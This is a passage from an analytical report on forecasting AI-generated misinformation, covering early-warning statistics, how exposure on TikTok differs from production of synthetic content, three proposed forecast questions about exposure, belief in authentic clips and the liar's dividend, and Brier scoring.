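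Weekly surveys could detect slower recovery, but they would take many interviews. With 1,000 interviews a week, sampling error would hide part of the pattern, but the correlation between one week and the next would still rise from about 0.17 to 0.61. A year of data before the change and a year after, or 104,000 interviews in total, would usually show that rise. Records that accumulate anyway, such as a fact-checking desk's daily log or a newspaper's daily visits, are more promising. The desk's log is the best candidate because there is a known reason for its recovery to slow. A desk near its capacity needs much longer to clear a burst of claims.

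Rising variance alone is an unreliable warning of slower recovery, even with good data. If the weekly shocks double in size during a war, the variance rises fourfold, from 1.3 to 5.3, although recovery is just as quick. The correlation between one week and the next helps distinguish bigger shocks from slower recovery, because bigger shocks leave it unchanged.

The method may not apply to societies, because it works for systems that lose stability gradually before they tip. A single enormous shock could overwhelm a society without warning, or the society could decline smoothly and never tip. Nobody has shown that belief in evidence has a tipping point, so a rise in these statistics should change a risk forecast only slightly, and the absence of a rise should not reassure forecasters.

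### Forecasting exposure when AI outpaces expectations

The United Nations panel writes that AI development is outpacing earlier expert assessments. Its report charts the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks. The leading score rose by 15.3 points a year after April 2024, compared with 8.1 points a year before then. Image generators have also improved quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares pictures that leading generators made from the same prompt between March 2022 and November 2025, and the later ones are far more realistic.

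It would be easy to conclude that exposure to synthetic content will also outrun the forecasts. That may be right for what generators can do and for how much they produce. Exposure also depends on how many people see each item, and measures of capability have little bearing on that. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. AI-made misinformation was about 6% of TikTok viewing on the SIMODS topics in October 2025:

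| Production grows | Views per item change to | Share of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times, as a forecaster expected | 50% of the old level | 9% |
| 10 times | 50% of the old level | 30% |
| 10 times | 15% of the old level | 9% |

The forecaster in the last row was badly wrong about production and exactly right about exposure. So it makes sense to forecast the two separately, with a much higher upper end for production. The best single guess for exposure may not need to change much, but a forecaster whose guess is 9% should still treat 30% as a real possibility.

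If most forecasters err in the same direction, averaging their forecasts doesn't remove the error. If a monitoring team underestimates how fast generators will improve, its detectors and sample fakes will also go out of date sooner than it planned.

### Three forecast questions

A good forecast question has a published source, a fixed threshold, and a rule for what happens if the source changes. It also has to be about the right thing. "Will misinformation return to first place in the World Economic Forum's next two-year ranking?" would resolve cleanly, but the answer would depend largely on how worried executives are about tariffs. These three are harder to run and more informative:

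1. **Exposure.** Will AI-made misinformation account for at least 10% of TikTok viewing on the SIMODS topics in the first wave with fieldwork in 2027? The answer comes from multiplying two figures that Science Feedback publishes for the four countries together, the prevalence of misinformation and the AI-made share of it. The October 2025 value was 6.0%. AI-written text doesn't count. If TikTok supplies a random sample, the figure from the old keyword method decides. The question is void if Science Feedback hasn't published both figures by 30 June 2028.

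2. **Belief in authentic evidence.** Between February 2027 and February 2028, will the share of authentic clips that people call real fall by at least four points? A survey team shows the same 40 unpublished clips in both months to 2,500 new adults in each SIMODS country. "Not sure" counts as not calling the clip real, and answers about clips that a respondent recognises are left out. The four countries count equally. The question is void if the team changes its survey company or interviews fewer than 2,000 people in any country.

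3. **The liar's dividend.** In the next American experiment on real scandal videos, will a false claim of fakery raise support by at least 0.2 standard deviations compared with silence? The experiment that counts is the first one registered in a public archive after 1 January 2027 with at least 800 people in each group. If it tests several false claims, the average decides. The question is void if the results aren't public by the end of 2029.

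The thresholds are set so that chance alone is unlikely to cross them. Sampling error in the second question is about one point, so chance is unlikely to produce a four-point fall. In the third, the 2022 estimate for video was about 0.11 with both claims combined, and the threshold of 0.2 is nearly two standard errors above that.

The third question is about the first experiment registered rather than the first published, because researchers are more likely to publish striking results. If the chosen team never reports its results, the question should stay void, because moving on to the next study would bring back this publication bias.

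Forecasters can also answer the second question twice, once assuming that exposure reaches 10% and once assuming that it doesn't. Someone who gives 35% and 15% expects belief in authentic evidence to suffer more when exposure is high. Someone who gives 20% both times is a sceptic in Simon and Altay's sense. People can use the two numbers to compare their positions in this long-running argument, but the gap between them isn't a pure estimate of cause and effect, since a war could raise both exposure and doubt.

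The usual score for the answers is the squared error, or Brier score, where lower is better. A forecaster who says 20% scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does, while saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Three questions are far too few to tell skill from luck. A team that asked the same three every year in ten countries would have 30 answers a year, although a single worldwide event, such as the release of a much better video generator, could affect many of them in the same way.
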